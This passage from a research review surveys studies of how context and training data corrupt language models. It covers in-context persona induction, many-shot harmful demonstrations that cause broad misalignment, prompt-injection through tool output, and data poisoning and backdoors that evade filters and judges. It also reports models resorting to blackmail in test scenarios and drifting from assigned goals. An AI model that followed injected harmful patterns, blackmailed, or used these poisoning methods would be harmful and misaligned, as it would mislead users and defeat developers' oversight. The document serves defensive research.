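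The task was deliberately simple. The prompt contained a list of words with a number for each, and on every turn the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. When Qwen3-32B answered without written reasoning, it was almost perfect on the first turn, but fewer than half of its attempts were still free of mistakes after 15 turns.

To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy on turn 100. An answer counted as correct if it added the right number to the previous total, even if that total was wrong. Accuracy was below its starting level even with an error-free history, which shows that length alone had an effect. It fell further as the share of errors rose. The team calls this second effect self-conditioning and suggests that it arises because models are trained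 to predict what comes next, and another error is more likely after a history full of errors.

Larger models were no less affected than smaller ones, but models that reasoned before each answer were unaffected. With reasoning, GPT-5 could carry out more than 2,100 steps in a single turn.

Reasoning protects models less well on harder problems. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, put one or two failed solutions to a problem into the context and told 11 reasoning models to check them before solving the problem again. Accuracy typically fell by 10 to 20 percentage points. On 132 science questions, gpt-oss-120b's accuracy fell from 58.2 percent to 35.7 percent with one failed solution and to 31.9 percent with two. Stronger models lost less accuracy. With one failed solution, GPT-5 lost at most 6.3 points and Gemini 3 Pro at most 3.9 points on any of four sets of contest maths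 problems.

The failed solutions came from three strong open models, and the team used only questions that those models got right some of the time. The losses would probably be smaller on easier questions.

Telling the models that the solution was wrong did not remove the effect. In a puzzle that asks for an arithmetic expression equal to 24, their new answers were still similar in structure to the failed one. Some models recovered when their own reasoning correctly identified the mistake, but gpt-oss-20b did not.

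False passages in the context are a problem for systems that repeatedly ask a model to improve its own work. When Cheng and colleagues gave gpt-oss-20b its previous answer and asked for a better one, its accuracy fell over successive rounds. Taking the most common answer from independent attempts raised accuracy instead, because no attempt could influence another.

The two studies' findings about reasoning may differ because they used different tasks. A model adding one number to a total can calculate the next step afresh, whatever mistakes came before. A failed solution to a hard problem, however, contains an approach to the same question the model has to answer, which the model may follow.

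A model's initial reliability on a problem is also a poor predictor of whether earlier mistakes in the context will mislead it. *Pigeonholing* (2026) reports 50 separate attempts at each problem, with and without such mistakes. Accuracy without them was only weakly related to accuracy with them, and they could mislead models even on problems the models had initially answered with confidence.

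## How a few examples in the context change a model's conduct

Text in the context can change a model's conduct as well as the accuracy of its answers. When a prompt presents a few pieces of reckless advice as the model's own earlier answers, some models go on to give reckless advice on unrelated subjects. A model may also react little to the first examples and then change rapidly after some more.

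### Why behaviour can change suddenly

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, explain sudden changes with Bayes' rule. They consider the odds that a model answers as a target persona, such as a psychopath, rather than in any other way. These odds start low, and each example that fits the persona adds evidence for it:

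log odds of the persona = b + γN^(1−α),

where N is the number of examples and b is the natural logarithm of the odds before any examples. The constant γ sets the strength of the evidence, and α sets how quickly additional examples lose their force. The probability of the persona is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−log odds)),

which gives an S-shaped curve known as a sigmoid.

Suppose the odds start at 1 to 1,000, so b is −6.9. Suppose also that γ is 1 and α is 0.5, so the evidence equals √N.

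| Examples | Evidence | Log odds | Probability of the persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −6.9 | 0.1% |
| 16 | 4.0 | −2.9 | 5% |
| 48 | 6.9 | 0.0 | 50% |
| 100 | 10.0 | 3.1 | 96% |

The first 16 examples supply more evidence than the next 32, but they raise the probability by only 5 percentage points, compared with 45, because evidence barely changes a probability that is close to zero. A tester who stopped at 16 examples would think the model was nearly stable, although it was already more than halfway to the tipping point.

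An ideal Bayesian learner would gain the same evidence from every independent example, so α would be zero, and seven examples would be enough to reach even odds in the case above. Bigelow and colleagues let the evidence grow more slowly because earlier experiments found that models predict each new example in a series better than the last, but by less each time. For the nth example, the part of the loss that more examples can remove is about A/n^α, where A is a constant. Adding this up over N examples gives roughly A·N^(1−α)/(1−α), which is the evidence term in the formula with γ = A/(1−α).

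### Tests of the formula

Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula on versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B trained to follow instructions. They used five personas: a psychopath, a Machiavellian, a narcissist, a moral nihilist and someone who believes that life has no meaning. In each question, they gave the model a statement and asked whether it would say such a thing. They included up to 128 earlier questions in the context, with the persona's yes-or-no answers, and measured the probability that the model assigned to the persona's answer to a new question.

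They also steered the models by adding a multiple m of a persona vector to the activations. The vector was the difference between the average activations for answers that fit the persona and for answers that did not. According to their theory, steering adds a·m to the log odds, where a is a constant, so it has the same effect as changing the odds the model started with. The number of examples needed for even odds is then

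N* = (−(a·m + b) / γ)^(1/(1−α)).

In the worked example, steering that adds 2 to the log odds lowers N* from 48 to 24, and steering that subtracts 2 raises it from 48 to 79.

For Llama-3.1-8B, the formula's predictions had an average correlation of 0.98 with held-out data, and its predictions of the tipping point had a correlation of 0.97. The other two models had similar results, apart from a correlation of 0.91 for Qwen's tipping points. The formula also fitted Llama-3.1-70B, which began to match the personas after just a few examples.

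These correlations mostly show that the formula can fill gaps between measured points. The team fitted four numbers (a, b, γ and α) to results averaged over many sets of examples, and the held-out data came from the same experiments at other steering strengths. The formula has not predicted the tipping point of a new model or persona in advance.

The good fit also does not prove that the models adopted a character. The correlation was 0.96 in another test that involved no persona, in which examples in the context led a model to swap the labels "positive", "neutral" and "negative" for financial news.

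Steering did not always work. When the team added too large a multiple of the vector, the models' answers approached chance, even after many examples. In another model, Phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect. The formula also assumes that steering shifts the log odds by the same amount in every context. But in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) found that the same steering could change a model's answers in opposite directions at different points in a conversation.

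### Is it really Bayesian?

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, object to the whole Bayesian approach. They tested whether language models have the martingale property, which any Bayesian learner must have when the order of the data does not matter. For example, a learner that has seen some coin tosses might give the next toss a 70 percent chance of heads. If it simulates that toss from its own forecast and updates on the result, its new forecast may be higher or lower, but the average of the new forecasts over many such simulations must still be 70 percent. Otherwise the forecast would drift without any new information.

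Falck and colleagues found that language models violated this property, and that the models' uncertainty did not shrink with more data as Bayesian learning requires. They conclude that in-context learning is not Bayesian. Bigelow and colleagues' formula could still describe average behaviour, since it already departs from ideal Bayesian learning when α is above zero. But the result is a reason not to treat the formula as an account of the calculation inside the model.

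Two other experiments give the Bayesian reading some support. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) measures the probability a model assigns to each token of text written in character when the prompt does not mention the character. The probability starts low and rises over several dozen tokens towards the level for a prompt that does mention the character. This would happen if the odds shifted from the assistant to the character, but also if the model were just adapting to an unfamiliar style.

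*Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) treats a model's activations as a weighted mixture of vectors for three personas. After many statements from one persona, that persona's weight averaged 0.96. A final weight near 1 is not surprising, because each vector was an average over contexts with 128 statements from the persona.

### From narrow examples to broad misalignment

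Bigelow and colleagues' persona tests used new questions of the same kind as the examples, so they do not show whether bad conduct spreads to other subjects. When Nikita Afonin and colleagues put narrow examples of bad conduct in the context, some models did give misaligned answers to unrelated questions. According to Liu and colleagues, Afonin's team explains this as a conflict between safety and following the context, and found that instructions to prioritize the context strengthened the effect.

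As mentioned earlier, Liu and colleagues tested Gemini 3.1 Pro with 2 to 64 pieces of reckless financial advice. They also tested it with common false beliefs, as a less harmful comparison. The table shows the share of coherent answers that were misaligned.

| Examples | After reckless financial advice | After false beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40.6% | 3.3% |
| 4 | 39.7% | 16.1% |
| 8 | 39.7% | 14.3% |
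| 16 | 27.4% | 17.2% |
| 32 | 9.4% | 15.6% |
| 64 | 7.8% | 12.7% |

Two pieces of reckless advice had as much effect as eight. Under the formula, either the odds of a reckless persona were not very low to begin with, or each example was strong evidence for it. But the formula cannot explain why the rate later fell, because it only allows examples that fit the persona to raise the odds. Liu and colleagues report that Gemini refused more often as the context grew. Perhaps a long run of harmful advice also makes an attack more obvious, in which case the formula would need a third hypothesis besides its current two. The number of examples may also not have caused the fall, since the test used only one set of examples.

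### Demonstrations and documents

The prompts in earlier experiments both exposed the model to harmful text and set up a pattern for it to continue. Liu and colleagues separated these effects by giving Gemini the same eight harmful answers in two formats. In the demonstration format, each answer followed the user's question that had prompted it, and the prompt ended with an empty space for the assistant's next answer. In the document format, the answers appeared word for word as snippets to consult, without the questions.

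For each of two topics, the team drew ten separate sets of eight answers and asked 64 questions after each set, which gave 640 answers per condition.

| Topic of the harmful advice | Misaligned after demonstrations | Misaligned after documents | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 30.6% | 0.6% | 30.0 points |
| Extreme sports | 32.3% | 0.8% | 31.6 points |

The difference ranged from 11 to 44 points across sets. One question came from someone who felt isolated after moving abroad. After the demonstrations, Gemini advised cutting off all contact with friends and family back home. After the documents, it said that feeling isolated was normal and suggested learning a few basic phrases.

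Some of the 64 questions concerned money or physical danger, so the team repeated the analysis with only the 35 that had no link to money, health, danger or crime. The rates of misconduct after demonstrations hardly changed, at 28.6 and 31.4 percent, compared with 1.1 and 1.4 percent after documents. The misconduct had therefore spread well beyond the topics of the examples.

In a further test, the team used 35 new questions and four prompt layouts. The differences were larger, between 51 and 68 points, partly because the new questions came from a collection designed to bring out bad traits. In seven of the eight combinations of topic and layout, the documents caused no misaligned answers. In the eighth, sports advice in a plain transcript, 11.4 percent of answers were misaligned. Presenting harmful text as a document therefore does not always make it harmless.

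The topics ranked differently than they do in fine-tuning. Bad medical advice strongly misaligned the models that Saxena fine-tuned, but as demonstrations in a prompt, it gave Gemini a misalignment rate of only 4.7 percent. The experiments used different models, so this is weak evidence that a dataset's effect in fine-tuning is a poor guide to its effect in a prompt.

### The role of an invitation to continue

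Demonstrations and documents differ in several ways, including the headings, the questions and the empty space at the end. To find out which features matter, Liu and colleagues presented the same eight pieces of financial advice in several forms.

| How the prompt presented the advice | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 37.5% |
| Documents | 0.0% |
| Questions and answers labelled as negative examples | 0.0% |
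| Questions and answers labelled as other people's cases | 0.8% |
| Log of an assistant's answers | 3.9% |
| Log of an assistant's answers, with a request to continue in the same way | 52.3% |
| Documents, with a request to continue in the same way | 68.0% |

The question-and-answer format had almost no effect with a label instructing the model not to treat the answers as its own pattern. But a request to continue made even documents more harmful than the original demonstrations.

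When the context contained safe advice of the same length as the harmful advice, Gemini gave no misaligned answers, whether or not the prompt asked it to continue the advice. When the advice was harmful, asking Gemini to continue it raised the rate of misaligned answers from 0.0 to 54.3 percent for finance and from 1.4 to 54.3 percent for sports. Liu and colleagues conclude that broad misalignment from context requires both harmful content and a cue to continue it.

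A description can also supply the content. In a related experiment, describing a reckless persona without giving any examples produced rates of 68.8 percent for finance and 42.2 percent for sports, compared with 41.4 and 23.4 percent when examples were used.

Experiments that explicitly ask the model to copy a reckless style are weaker evidence of emergent misalignment than those with plain demonstrations, because the model may simply be following instructions. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this would produce the same results. Plain demonstrations contain no such instruction, although the empty space at the end implies one.

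The same cue matters when a search system supplies the text. Liu and colleagues built a collection of documents, half of which gave harmful advice, and asked Gemini questions on the same topics. When they presented the search results as evidence in the prompt, 1.0 percent of Gemini's answers about finance and 2.6 percent of those about sports were unsafe. When they asked Gemini to follow the behaviour in the same results, the rates were 18.8 and 54.5 percent.

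### Gemini and Grok

Liu and colleagues also tested whether it matters who appears to have written the harmful text. They put the same answers either in the assistant's earlier turns or in a tool's output, then asked Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.1 to continue the pattern.

| Model and topic | Misaligned after assistant's turns | Misaligned after tool output |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini, finance | 52.4% | 44.8% |
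| Gemini, sports | 45.7% | 45.7% |
| Grok, finance | 35.2% | 1.0% |
| Grok, sports | 19.0% | 1.9% |

Without the request, the rate was at most 4.8 percent in every condition. Gemini followed the request almost equally whether the harmful answers appeared in the assistant's turns or in tool output, while Grok followed it mainly when they appeared to be its own. In one answer after the assistant's turns, Grok called for executing all criminals immediately. Asked the same question after the tool output, it declined to continue the pattern.

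The contrast in Grok is large but uncertain, since it was no longer statistically significant after the team corrected for multiple tests. If the contrast is real, an attacker who can corrupt only a web page or a file would have much less influence over Grok than over Gemini. The attacker would have more influence over Grok in a system that merges tool output and assistant turns into one block of text, because merging them removes the cue Grok seems to use.

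### Models that showed no difference

GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 gave no misaligned answers after either demonstrations or documents. Kimi K2.5 showed a small difference of 6.2 points for false beliefs and almost none for finance. Grok's differences were 12.5 points for false beliefs and 10.9 for finance.

The zeros for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 come from only 32 answers per condition, so the true rates of misaligned answers could be as high as about 11 percent. Both models reacted much less than Gemini, but the test is too small to show whether they reacted less than Grok. It also compared only plain demonstrations with documents, so it does not show how these models would respond to an explicit request to continue.

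Liu and colleagues tested open Qwen models with 7 to 72 billion parameters and two open Mistral models, some with up to 128 examples. None was consistently more misaligned after demonstrations than after documents. Most refused to answer or became incoherent. Qwen3-32B without reasoning was an exception, with misalignment rates of 9.6 percent after 128 demonstrations of sports advice and 7.7 percent after documents. In that model, a very long run of harmful text seemed to have some effect whether the prompt presented it as demonstrations or as documents.

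*Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) tests agents in a simulated stock market. Recent models mostly kept to their assigned goal, even under pressure to abandon it, but they often drifted when the context already contained the actions of a weaker agent that had drifted from the goal. Only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently. A model's ability to put high-priority instructions first did not reliably predict its resistance.

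### Changes without bad examples

Conversation can shift a model's answers even when the context contains no examples of bad conduct. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models the same questions before and after a task. After ten rounds of debate with another model, GPT-5 had changed its stated position on 54.7 percent of questions about moral dilemmas and safety, and Claude Sonnet 4 on 24.9 percent.

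After reading long political texts, GPT-5 changed its position on 13.5 percent of political questions, Claude Sonnet 4 on 18.4 percent and Grok 4 on 27.2 percent. A model easily swayed in debate may therefore not be the one most swayed by reading. The two tasks used different questions, so the figures do not show whether debate has a stronger effect than reading. For the safety questions, the team chose requests that one model accepted and another refused. Some models may have been about equally likely to accept or refuse these requests, which is where Bigelow and colleagues' formula predicts the fastest change.

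The models' stated positions did not fully predict their actions. After a debate, GPT-5 changed its stated position about twice as often as Claude Sonnet 4, but when the models had to choose an action instead, both changed their choice about 40 percent of the time.

*The Assistant Axis* (2026) measures a similar drift inside models, using a direction in their activations that separates the usual assistant from other personas. In three open models, activations moved along this direction away from the assistant during conversations that resembled therapy or explored the philosophy of AI.

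### Corruption or correct inference?

Whether a few bad examples count as corrupting a model depends on what the model is supposed to infer from its context. On one reading, a model that follows them is doing exactly what its training taught it. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) applies the persona account of emergent misalignment to assistants in general. It argues that training after pretraining makes a helpful assistant the most likely persona, and that the conversation then supplies further evidence about which kind of assistant is speaking. If the assistant has given reckless advice eight times, it is reasonable to predict that it will do so a ninth time. Attacks that use very many examples work the same way, by supplying overwhelming evidence that the assistant complies with every request.

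Developers have also used examples in the context for good purposes. Marks and colleagues describe a 2021 prompt containing fourteen conversations with a helpful assistant, which made a pretrained model behave like one. A model that ignored such examples would be less useful.

The difference between demonstrations and documents fits this reading well. Someone who quotes bad advice has not necessarily given it, so a quotation should count for less than the assistant's own words. Lampinen and colleagues found a similar contrast in Gemma 3 27B. They trained a classifier to tell true from false answers using the model's activations, then replayed a conversation in which an AI discusses its own consciousness. On questions about the model's consciousness, the activations for true answers moved to the classifier's "false" side and those for false answers moved to its "true" side. The activations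 for general science questions stayed mostly the same. A story about a conscious AI had a much weaker effect than the conversation.

When two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, the model's activations switched back and forth with the side it was taking. Lampinen and colleagues think that the model was playing a role and that its underlying knowledge had not changed. The effect was weaker in a 12-billion-parameter version and almost absent in a 4-billion-parameter one, so it may grow with a model's ability to adapt to context.

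On the other reading, the model has been corrupted, because the user needs good advice, not a likely continuation of the text. The person who felt isolated abroad had not asked for a reckless answer. The examples may also misrepresent how the model has behaved. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, Gemini had never given the harmful answers that the prompt attributed to the assistant, and nothing in the context proved that it had. The false attribution gave it no reason to start answering that way.

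The two readings describe the same calculation but give it different goals. Bad examples can be good evidence of what text comes next even when they are poor evidence of how to help the user. The results for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 suggest that a few bad examples need not lead a capable model to behave badly, although there were too few answers to rule out a weak effect.

The evidence that a persona causes the broad misconduct is also incomplete. Liu and colleagues found a direction in the activations of gpt-oss-20b that marked the combination of harmful content and a request to continue. Steering the model away from it lowered the misalignment rate from 20.3 percent to between 12.5 and 18.8 percent, but steering along random or unrelated directions had similar effects. Bigelow and colleagues used steering to control yes-or-no answers about a persona, but none of these studies showed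 the same control over misalignment that spreads from a few examples in the context.

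## What training and data handling have been shown to reduce

Gemini 3.1 Pro often gave misaligned answers after a few bad examples in the context, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 gave none. Differences like this suggest that sensitivity to corrupted text depends partly on how developers train a model, and that better training could reduce it. Researchers have tested many training and data-handling measures. Several work well on the problem they were designed for, but most have a weakness that an attacker could exploit or that ordinary data could trigger by accident.

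### Training on noisy inputs

If distractors confuse models because their training contexts were too tidy, training on untidy ones should help. Lee and colleagues tested this with NoisyInstruct, a dataset in which some questions come with a distractor, some with a helpful hint, some with both and some with neither. They trained three open models on it in different ways:

- *Supervised fine-tuning* taught the model to imitate the answers in the dataset.
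- *Outcome reward* used reinforcement learning, with a reward whenever another model judged the final answer correct.
- *Rationale-aware reward*, or RARE, added a reward for finding the right source. While reasoning, the model had to copy or paraphrase the helpful information between two tags, and the judge compared it with the correct passage.

The table shows each model's average score on NoisyBench, using the harmonic mean.

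| Model and distractor | No extra training | Fine-tuning | Outcome reward | Outcome reward and RARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, random documents | 35.7 | 21.2 | 38.1 | 44.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, random chats | 34.8 | 21.7 | 39.2 | 40.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, lookalikes | 24.6 | 16.7 | 31.5 | 33.4 |
| DeepSeek 8B, random documents | 11.6 | 8.9 | 19.5 | 23.9 |
| DeepSeek 8B, random chats | 23.0 | 17.4 | 21.6 | 26.5 |
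| DeepSeek 8B, lookalikes | 6.3 | 14.7 | 23.4 | 25.6 |
| Qwen3-30B, random documents | 45.5 | 32.1 | 46.2 | 47.6 |
| Qwen3-30B, random chats | 49.4 | 34.6 | 50.3 | 50.5 |
| Qwen3-30B, lookalikes | 41.6 | 27.5 | 42.3 | 44.4 |

Lee and colleagues report 55.5 for RARE on Qwen3-4B with random documents, but the harmonic mean of the 11 underlying scores is 44.6. The table uses 44.6.

Fine-tuning lowered the score in eight of the nine rows. Lee and colleagues attribute this to forgetting, saying that imitating the new answers overwrote abilities the models already had. Outcome reward mostly helped, but it also rewards a model that follows a distractor and still reaches the right answer, perhaps from memory. RARE rewards the step that distractors disrupt, and it gave the best result in every row. It also steadily reduced the share of reasoning that followed a distractor during training.

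The gains were small for the largest model, between 2 and 7 percent. The largest gain was a fourfold rise for the 8-billion-parameter model with lookalikes, but much of that rise comes from using a harmonic mean when one score was near zero. With an ordinary average, that model's score rose from 27 to 42, compared with 48 for the untrained model without distractors. Some of this may be general improvement, because Lee and colleagues report that RARE also raised scores without distractors. They therefore found no loss of ordinary ability.

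The training distractors were the same three kinds as the test distractors. A passage an attacker wrote to look like the correct source is a harder case, because a model that has learned to look for the useful source might choose that passage.

Simpler measures helped little. A prompt designed for working with large collections of documents raised or lowered the two Qwen models' scores by a few percent. Methods that rewrite or reorganise the context removed only some of the noise, and sometimes discarded information that the model needed.

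### Marking untrusted text

Developers can also tell a model which parts of its context to distrust. Liu and colleagues gave a model harmful answers along with a request to continue in the same style. In one version the request was direct, and in another it came with a false claim of authority. They then added a system message that marked the passage as untrusted evidence, without changing the user's message.

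Without the system message, between 40.0 and 56.2 percent of answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, depending on the topic and the type of request. With it, none of the 105 answers in any of the four conditions was misaligned. A human rater who checked a sample agreed that all the answers given with the message were harmless, and marked 14 of 16 given without it as misaligned. The test prompts included the request to continue, which is the cue that brings out the misconduct, so this is better evidence than a low rate on plain questions would be. The label also had no obvious drawback, since the model could still use facts that appeared only in the marked passage.

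However, the message changed both the apparent source of the text and the priority of its instructions, so the experiment does not show which one mattered. Liu and colleagues did not test attacks refined to defeat the label or spread over several turns, and they do not present the label as a general defence against prompt injection.

A label like this works only if the model gives the system message priority over the rest of the context. Developers can train for that with examples in which instructions from different sources conflict, rewarding the model for obeying the higher-ranked source. The system message usually ranks first, then the user, then text from tools. This training strongly inclines the model to follow the ranking but does not guarantee it, because commands and data still pass through the same attention mechanism. It also may not help the model resist bad examples that contain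 no instruction. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, agents' skill at ranking instructions was a poor predictor of how well they resisted such examples.

### Filtering training data

Removing bad examples before training works well when a filter can recognise each one as suspicious. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) first tested its filters on known attacks. A model judge given a description of the attack found every poisoned example in four datasets: one of harmless facts about Adolf Hitler, one about Israeli dishes, and two that hid coded messages in ordinary-looking answers. It wrongly flagged almost no clean examples. A simpler filter, which looks for unusually frequent words, caught all the Hitler facts but none of the examples about Israeli dishes.

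The team then built an attack whose training data contained no visibly suspicious examples. They told a teacher model, usually Gemma-3-12B, to love a target such as Ronald Reagan and to answer everyday prompts concisely. They threw out every answer that matched any of about 100 patterns related to the target, or that a judge rated as even slightly favourable to it in any of three readings. The remaining examples were tasks such as converting 15 degrees Celsius to 59 Fahrenheit. Models fine-tuned on these answers often named the target when asked for their favourite president, religion or country.

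Unlike ordinary subliminal learning, this attack also works between different models, since answers from Gemma changed GPT-4.1, Llama and Qwen models as well.

The filters and judges flagged at most 6 percent of the poisoned examples, which is about how often they flagged clean ones. The table shows how often the students named the target after each defence, averaged over four targets. In the two "informed" rows, the defence was built with knowledge of the attack.

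| Defence | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 Mini |
|---|---|---|
| Removing a random tenth of the data | 57% | 60% |
| Informed word-frequency filter | 60% | 61% |
| Informed model judge | 52% | 50% |
| Paraphrasing every answer | 39% | 33% |

Paraphrasing cut the average rate by about a third in one model and nearly half in the other, so Draganov and colleagues understate its effect when they call even the largest reductions marginal. But paraphrasing was unreliable, and when the target was the United Kingdom, the rate in GPT-4.1 Mini rose from 36 to 52 percent. A classifier that the team trained on actual poisoned examples stopped the attack when the target was Stalin but failed for the other three targets.

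A likely reason is that the trait is spread across the dataset rather than confined to particular examples. Draganov and colleagues suggest that models learn from pretraining which phrases go with which subjects, and that the teacher's bias toward its target slightly shifts its wording throughout the dataset. The judge caught a few obvious signs, such as a condolence that addressed the reader as "love" in a pro-British dataset, but removing those left thousands of fainter signals. The attack was also much stronger with open-ended prompts, which give the teacher more freedom in its wording.

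The experiments favour the attacker because nearly all of the datasets were entirely poisoned. Unlike the backdoors that Souly and colleagues planted, this attack depends on the share of poisoned examples. Mixing 2,000 poisoned examples with 3,000 clean ones worked as well as mixing 4,000 with 6,000. Someone who controls a small part of a dataset would therefore achieve much less. The planted traits were also harmless preferences, and the team did not formally test whether human reviewers would notice anything.

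Draganov and colleagues tested a version with a trigger, training models on 25,000 poisoned and 25,000 clean examples to favour Catholicism when a prompt mentioned Reagan. This backdoor also survived both the informed judge and paraphrasing.

### Replacing answers instead of removing them

Filtering can also fail without an attacker. Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* examines unwanted traits that Gemini models pass on when their answers are used to train later models. Two such traits are refusing to believe that the year is 2026 and resorting to blackmail in an artificial test scenario. The researchers fine-tuned the pretrained version of Gemini 3 Flash on answers to 10,000 prompts from Olmo 3's data. The model showed both traits when Gemini 3.1 Pro had written the answers, but not when it trained on Olmo's original answers.

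The researchers then looked for the examples responsible. In 734 of the 10,000 prompts, at least one of the two answers mentioned a date. Dropping those prompts had almost no effect on the confusion about dates, but keeping the prompts and replacing their answers with Olmo's removed it. They found the same for blackmail with 540 prompts that involved role-play.

When prompts about dates are missing from the training data, the model seems to infer how to answer them from the rest of Gemini's answers. Keeping the prompts and substituting the answers gives the model a different response to learn. The researchers are unsure whether the remaining answers convey a whole persona or just contain milder versions of the trait.

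Replacing the answers requires another model that lacks the trait, and that model's answers may be worse or have different faults. Olmo 3 may avoid blackmail only because it rarely notices the opportunity. This does not seem to explain the improvement in Gemini. After training on Olmo's answers, Gemini noticed the opportunity slightly less often, but it also resorted to blackmail less often when it did notice. A third trait, expressing distress after repeated criticism, hardly depended on which model had written the answers.

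Some datasets contain nothing that a filter could count as a violation. In *Motivated reasoning can transfer through supervised distillation*, Koghuashvili (2026) started with a model that had learned to favour gambles and sometimes made up reasons for breaking rules against them. Other models picked up this habit when trained on its answers, in some cases even when the training dilemmas allowed either choice.

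### Tracing a behaviour to its examples

Instead of judging how examples look, researchers can estimate what each one does to the model. Suppose a training step on example z moves the weights by −η·g_z, where g_z is the gradient of the loss on z and η is the learning rate. The loss on some other text t, such as a misaligned answer, then changes by about

−η × (g_z · g_t),

where g_t is the gradient for t and the dot is the sum of the products of matching entries. If the two gradients point in similar directions, training on z makes t more probable. Influence functions refine this estimate by taking the curvature of the loss into account. A developer can rank all the training examples by their scores, then remove or rewrite those at the top.

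The rankings are only partly reliable. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, found that the examples with the highest scores are on average relevant to the behaviour in question, but the kind and proportion of relevant examples depend on the behaviour, the size of the model and the method. Riedl (2026), in *Capability Provenance in Language Models*, found scores for single pretraining documents too noisy to show which parts of a corpus support which abilities. Adding the scores up over 576 combinations of topic and format made this clearer. When Riedl made a model forget the topics with high scores, it lost more of the matching ability than in comparison runs with random documents. Scores like these could help a developer find a bad region of the web, but probably not a few hundred planted pages.

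Tracing does better on small fine-tuning datasets. In *GhostBusters*, Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda developed a method that identifies a planted trait without being told what it is, and tested it on the datasets from *Phantom Transfer*. According to an AI-written news summary, Barlark's *Researchers Find the Ghost, Admit It Only Haunts the Lab* (2026), the method gave the four datasets the labels British spelling, devotional language, US politics and Soviet history. The summary also reports that replacing 1 percent of the poisoned answers with clean versions cut the rate at which a model named the target from 63 to 31 percent when the team's best tracing method chose the answers. The rate was 54 percent when a model judge chose them and 61 percent when they were chosen at random.

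If those figures are right, some innocent-looking answers have far more effect than others, and gradients can be used to identify them when a reader cannot. But the test was unusually easy because every poisoned answer had a clean version for comparison and replacement, which a real developer would not have. According to the summary, the methods were also slow and expensive, and an attacker could use the same ranking to choose which answers to plant.

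### Auditing the mixture and the trained model

A method that scores examples one at a time can miss effects that arise only in combination. The number lists that Clarke and colleagues used had no effect alone but created a backdoor when mixed with clean lists. A developer who buys data from several suppliers and tests each batch separately could therefore approve every batch and still end up with a backdoored model.

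Clarke and colleagues think a model that learns from several specialised models could accidentally pick up an unwanted trait that appears only on some subjects. For example, if the model that wrote the medical answers has the trait, the other models' answers act as clean data, and the student may show the trait only on medical questions. They suggest removing anything that identifies the source, such as a template or tag, before mixing the data. They have not tested this, and it would not help when the subject matter itself is the trigger.

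It is safer to audit a model that has trained on the whole mixture, but triggers make this difficult too. When Draganov and colleagues asked models about their favourite things, a judge noticed something odd in every test of the ordinary Phantom Transfer attack, compared with 30 percent of tests on a clean model. The same questions were much less effective on models with the trigger version. Petri, a tool that uses one model to question another, barely distinguished any of the poisoned models from clean ones.

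Developers may be able to detect poisoning from a model's activations without knowing the trigger. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared models' activations before and after fine-tuning on a narrow subject. Fine-tuning left strong biases in the activations, and simple tools could identify the subject from them. This method would suit a developer who still has the original model. A little poison in a broad mixture is harder to detect than a dataset about one subject, and its traces may be fainter.

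### Changing the training process

Developers can also limit how far fine-tuning moves a model, by minimising

loss on the new examples + β × distance from the original model.

The distance can measure changes in the weights or in the probabilities the model gives its answers. A larger β limits side effects more, but also limits how well the model can learn the task. A low learning rate has a similar effect. In Schreiber and Goldstein's experiment, it removed most of GPT-4o's emergent misalignment with little loss of performance on the coding task. Conditional misalignment could still remain after training at a low learning rate.

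Clarke and colleagues' regression account, which already includes a penalty of this kind (λ), suggests another limit. The table below shows the weight on the trigger in the earlier example with 100 poisoned rows when λ is ten times as large.

| Clean rows | Trigger weight, λ = 1 | Trigger weight, λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.98 | 0.83 |
| Unlimited | 0.99 | 0.91 |

The stronger penalty nearly halves the trigger weight when there are few clean rows, but most of the weight returns as the number of clean rows grows. This illustrates how a penalty could fail, and is not a measurement.

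The choice of optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights, can matter more. Clarke and colleagues normally used AdamW, the usual choice for language models, but when they trained Gemma-3-4b-it with plain stochastic gradient descent, it never answered Michael in German. AdamW scales each weight's step by the size of its recent gradients, so a faint but steady signal can still move a weight a long way. This may be why models trained with it pick up the traces in number lists. Plain gradient descent did not prevent every such effect. Qwen3-8B trained this way on the old bird names still took on the nineteenth-century persona, and now did so even without the trigger. Plain gradient descent also tends to train language models less effectively, so the harm from switching could outweigh the benefit.

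More targeted methods act on the activations linked to bad conduct. Restricting these activations during fine-tuning, as in *BLOCK-EM*, only delayed emergent misalignment. Steering a finished model has also had limited success against backdoors. Harabor, Ye and colleagues, in *Ghost Hunt*, tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models with up to 8 billion parameters. A steering direction built from general questions about hidden behaviour worked no better than random directions. One built from the trigger worked better, but a user who already knows the trigger has little need for it. No single adjustment switched off the backdoor across a whole family of models without breaking them. The researchers also warn that multiple-choice tests can miss the damage that steering does to a model's written answers, so a method may do more harm than those tests show.

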